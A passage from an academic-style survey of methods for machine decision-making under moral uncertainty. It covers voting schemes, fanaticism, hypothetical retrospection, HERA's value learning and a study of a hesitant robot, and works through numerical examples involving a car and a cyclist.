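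Factual uncertainty also complicates the second step, which requires ranking actions given a 0.667 probability of a cyclist. A rule-based view may rank only outcomes, and that ranking doesn't settle which risks are worth taking.

### Three language models and a vote

Takeshita and colleagues also implemented the procedure. They trained three copies of a language model on example judgements about utilitarianism, duties and virtues, gave them equal credences and combined their scores. On a test of everyday moral judgements, the three models were right in 76.5%, 71.5% and 77.1% of cases, and the combination was right in 82.3%.

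This is weak evidence that the procedure handles moral uncertainty well. Combining imperfect classifiers usually improves accuracy, whatever they classify, and the test contained no real dilemmas. The training data were also only loosely based on the theories. For instance, the utilitarian examples concerned the well-being of one person rather than everyone affected. The duty model's score was the probability that an act is permissible, so a score of 0.6 could mean that the act is mildly good or that the model isn't sure.

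Three doctoral students in philosophy compared the combined system with Delphi, a model trained on commonsense moral judgements. They agreed with the combined system on 14 of 16 pairs of cases and with Delphi on 13. Two thought neither system would help a non-expert, and all three thought neither would help an expert, because neither gives reasons.

Takeshita and colleagues give the three theories equal credence because surveys suggest that philosophers are split roughly equally among them. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) instead proposes representing moral disagreement in society with a small number of groups that have distinct moral preferences. Either method gives a robot usable numbers, but the share of people who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct.

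### Voting over a series of decisions

A robot makes many decisions in a row, and under a given moral view, most of them may matter little and a few may matter a lot. Ecoffet and Lehman designed two voting methods for robots that learn by trial and error. Both aim for "proportional say", meaning that a view's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of its numbers.

In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each moral view and tries to get the best result for it. Each program has an equal budget of votes for the whole task. At every step it can cast votes for or against each action, and the action with the highest credence-weighted total wins. A program can save its votes for the decisions that matter most to its view, which allows a kind of bargaining.

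But each program learns to vote tactically. If a view slightly favours one action, its program may spend all its votes on that action, so a compromise that is every view's second choice can't win. For example, if the lenient view favours moving fully right and the strict one favours holding position, the car will never edge over. Raising the stakes for one view may also fail to increase its influence. Ecoffet and Lehman often found it difficult to reach a stable result. They suggest, but didn't test, that a program might create high-stakes situations for its rivals to make them use up their votes.

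Variance voting prevents tactics by calculating the votes directly:

vote of view i for action a = C_i × (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

Q_i(s, a) is the total value, on view i, of taking action a in state s and then following the robot's shared policy. Assuming instead that the robot would follow view i in all later decisions would overestimate this value. μ_i(s) is the average of Q_i(s, a) over the actions available in s. σ_i measures how much the actions typically differ in value on view i, across all the situations the robot encounters.

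Because σ_i covers many situations, a view has more influence on decisions where the stakes are higher according to that view. Suppose the car's only situations are an alarm and a clear reading on the ordinary road. Then σ is 0.46 for the lenient view and 2.29 for the strict one, and the car's threshold is 0.29. Changing a view's unit no longer matters.

Changing the road does change the threshold, however. On the quiet road, where less is at stake on the strict view, the two values of σ are 0.49 and 0.54, and the threshold is 0.14. A car with these settings would accept a 20% risk to a cyclist on the busier road but refuse it on the quiet one. This is hard to justify, since the views, the credences and the risk are the same on both roads.

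Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems and reported that moral uncertainty can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from following a single theory. Their agents observe the true state, and the designer fixes the credences in each moral theory in advance.

### Extreme views

Even if the views share a unit, a view with very high stakes can dominate the average. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, one person has collapsed and will die without help. The left-hand room has four residents, with a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in a theory with a near-absolute duty to save anyone it finds in immediate danger.

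| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Duty theory (0.01) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot enters the right-hand room because of a theory in which it has almost no confidence.

The car has the same problem. Suppose the designer adds a third view, with a credence of 0.01, on which endangering a cyclist is 10,000 times as bad as failing to yield. The average weight rises from 7.4 to 107 and the threshold falls to 0.009. The car now stays in its lane even after a clear reading, although views with a total credence of 0.99 favour moving.

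Szabo and colleagues give the first formal definition of this problem. A rule is k-fanatical if, for any set of views and options, it is possible to add views with a total credence of at most k that override the others and determine the ranking of the options. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k, however small, and so is choosing the option whose lowest rating on any view is highest.

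They propose two alternatives. The first is a trimmed average, which ignores the most extreme ratings of each option, up to a total credence of k at either end. With k = 0.1, the car ignores the third view's rating of moving right, and the threshold returns to 0.135. This requires dividing by the remaining credence, a step that the printed definition omits but the firefighter example seems to include. The protection ends abruptly at the limit. If the third view had a credence of 0.11, the average would include its rating in full and the threshold would fall to about 0.0009.

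The second alternative is to choose the option with the highest median rating, weighted by credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that this method is never fanatical, but it ignores all other views once one view has a credence above 0.5. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, it always follows the lenient view, and the threshold is 0.5. They acknowledge this drawback and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

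Domination by an unlikely view may not always be a mistake. If a cyclist had a weight of 10,000 and the detector gave her a probability of 0.01, she would dominate the car's decision, and nobody would call that fanatical. But engineers can test whether the detector's probability is calibrated, while no such test exists for a credence in a moral view, even though the car's behaviour depends on it. If the designer had given the third view a credence of 0.001, the threshold would be 0.06 and the car would move after a clear reading.

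### Choosing what can be defended afterwards

Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure called hypothetical retrospection, in which a person imagines each way a decision could turn out and asks whether, looking back, she could still defend it given what she knew when she made it. The procedure doesn't require putting everything on one scale.

Suppose you can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If you toss the coin and lose, you have nothing, but you can defend the decision because the chance was well worth an apple. If you take the apple, you can't defend giving up that chance, so you should toss the coin. Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people often regret decisions over things they couldn't have known. He asks instead whether the decision was flawed given the information available at the time.

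Kolker and colleagues turned this into a program in 2023. For each possible outcome of each action, it generates an argument that the action was acceptable. An argument for one action then attacks an argument for another if the answer to two critical questions is yes:

1. Did the second outcome violate a moral principle that the first did not?
2. Was the second action more likely to violate that principle?

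For a utilitarian principle, the questions are whether the first outcome was better and whether the first action had the higher expected utility. An attack represents justified regret, since another action could foreseeably have avoided the violation. The program selects the action whose outcomes under attack have the lowest total probability. It can consider several moral theories at once and accepts verbal estimates such as "probable", which stands for about 75%.

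The test case is a library system that could recommend a useful book to a student the night before an exam, based on what other students have borrowed. A recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.54, but there is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out about this use of their data. If only passing counts, the system recommends the book. If the others finding out is five times as bad as passing is good, the expected utility of recommending the book is 0.54 − (0.05 × 5) = 0.29. This is slightly below the 0.30 for not recommending it, so the system doesn't.

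In the last version, it matters whether the student passes, and a rule also forbids misusing the data. Recommending the book certainly breaks the rule, so every outcome of that choice is under attack. Ignoring the book is under attack only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The program therefore chooses to ignore the book. It would do the same if the rule were trivial, because it considers how probable regret is, not how serious the violation is.

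This also affects the car. On the quiet road after an alarm, moving right has the lower expected cost on the lenient view. The outcome "moved into an empty lane", which costs nothing, therefore attacks both outcomes of staying. On the strict view, staying is better in expectation, so it attacks the outcome "moved towards a cyclist". The probability of justified regret is 0.154 for moving and 1 for staying, so the car moves right. It would move right at any p below 0.5, even if endangering a cyclist were a million times as bad as failing to yield on the strict view, and even if that view had most of the credence. The comparison itself is also questionable. If a cyclist is there, staying was better than moving on both views, but the program still counts staying as regrettable because moving into an empty lane would have been better.

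Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that combining incompatible theories could produce a "worst of both worlds" solution. Their program also allows a form of fanaticism, because it can rank some benefits as immeasurably greater than others. If it ranks a holiday that far above apples, for example, even a remote chance of the holiday outweighs a lifetime supply of apples.

### The lost insulin

Somebody has to list the outcomes of each action for the 2023 program. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to plans with several steps. It uses a Markov decision process with several moral theories in place of a single reward.

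In their example, a diabetic called Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simple version, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, so he survives by waiting with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with 0.15, only Carla dies with 0.15, and both die with 0.1. With a utility of −10 for each death, the expected utilities are

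steal: 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

wait: 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4

A utilitarian would therefore steal, while an absolute ban on theft requires waiting.

The planner first finds every plan that no other plan beats on all considerations, then compares the outcomes of these plans using the two critical questions. The designer ranks the theories instead of giving them credences, and can rank theories equally. A theory can't attack a plan that a higher-ranked theory prefers. For the car, ranking the strict view first would therefore block the lenient view's attacks on staying, and the threshold would be 0.05.

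The paper describes the plan's score, its "non-acceptability", as the probability of regret, but the formula multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of attacks on it, so the total can exceed 1. The score can also depend on how finely the model divides the outcomes. The program merges outcomes with the same moral worth, but a slight difference in worth is enough to create another attacker.

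The experiment uses a longer version with 20 steps of ten minutes. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each step without insulin, and Carla has a 0.1 chance once he has taken hers. He has a 0.2 chance of being caught on the way to her house, and he can leave money that may cover the cost.

| Theories and their ranking | Hal's plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steal | 0.109 |
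| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Both equal, plus a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation equal, Carla's welfare second | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

In the library, adding a rule reversed the decision, but here Hal steals despite the ban, probably because he often dies or gets caught before he can take anything, so the ban counts against only some of the plan's outcomes. Kolker and colleagues attribute the lower score in the last row to the compensation. That row also ranks Carla's welfare lower than the row above, so the table can't show how much the compensation contributed.

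The planner can also pursue an ordinary goal within a budget. Without a budget, a system that manages a company's investments might donate to charity until the company went bankrupt.

Each run took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, and runs with more theories generally took longer. But the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the search examined about 85% of them. The number of possible outcomes of a plan can grow exponentially with its length, and the program compares the outcomes of every remaining plan. Kolker and colleagues therefore expect running time and memory use to grow exponentially, and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

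The planner also treats the present state as known. A designer could include a possible cyclist as a chance event that follows the decision to move, as in the example above. But the model doesn't include observations, so it can't represent sensor uncertainty, and the planner can't work out whether the car should look again before moving.

### Learning what people value

The HERA library of ethical principles represents doubt about values with ordinary probabilities. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel demonstrate this in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* with a puzzle called Cake or Death. A robot can bake a cake or kill three people, and it doesn't know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. A cake is worth +1 or −1 and three deaths are worth +3 or −3, so there are four combinations, each with a starting probability of 0.25.

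The robot learns from praise and disapproval. It assumes that people praise something with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and the reverse for disapproval. Suppose it sees somebody praise a cake and then sees somebody condemn a killing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that cakes are good and deaths are bad rises from 0.25 to 0.40 and then to 0.64. For each principle, HERA then adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which an action is permissible:

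| | At the start | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of a killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect: bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto: bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto: kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

(The Pareto principle permits an action unless another is at least as good in every respect and better in some.)

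The praise doesn't change the probability that each action is permissible on the utilitarian principle, because if killing is good, it is better than baking a cake in any case. But a robot shouldn't choose by these probabilities, because they leave out the stakes. After the praise, baking and killing are equally likely to be permissible, but baking has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while killing has an expected utility of 0.

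As with learned norms, the robot is learning a fact about what people approve of, which may not determine what is morally right. HERA also doesn't combine the principles into one verdict, and Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about the effects of actions to future work.

### A robot that voices its doubts

One of their reasons for using several principles is that a robot can show uncertainty, hesitate and ask people for advice when the principles conflict. In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner tested how people judge a robot that expresses such doubt. They showed 80 German speakers a video of Immanuel, a 3D-printed robot head, discussing a trolley problem in which pushing a large man off a bridge would save five people. In one version of the video, the robot says plainly that it would push him. In the other, it gives the same answer but speaks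 more slowly, says "hm" and "I think, I would probably", and moves its eyes and head more.

Both groups gave the robot a median blame rating of 4 out of 5, and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Stellmach and Lindner then excluded the 27 people who already knew about trolley problems. The other 53 blamed the hesitant robot more than the confident one, with median ratings of 5 and 3.5 (p = 0.029). This is only weak evidence, because they chose the subgroup after the main test found no significant difference. Similar proportions thought the action was wrong (77% for the hesitant robot and 73% for the confident one), and the two robots received similar ratings for warmth, competence and morality.

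If the effect is real, it may be because the hesitant robot seemed more human, or because people thought it had considered the consequences and chosen to kill the man anyway. More than four in five participants said they would not push him, so the results may not apply to decisions that people approve of. The robot's doubt was also scripted and did not change its decision, so the study does not show how people would judge a robot that responds to moral doubt by stopping to ask them what to do.
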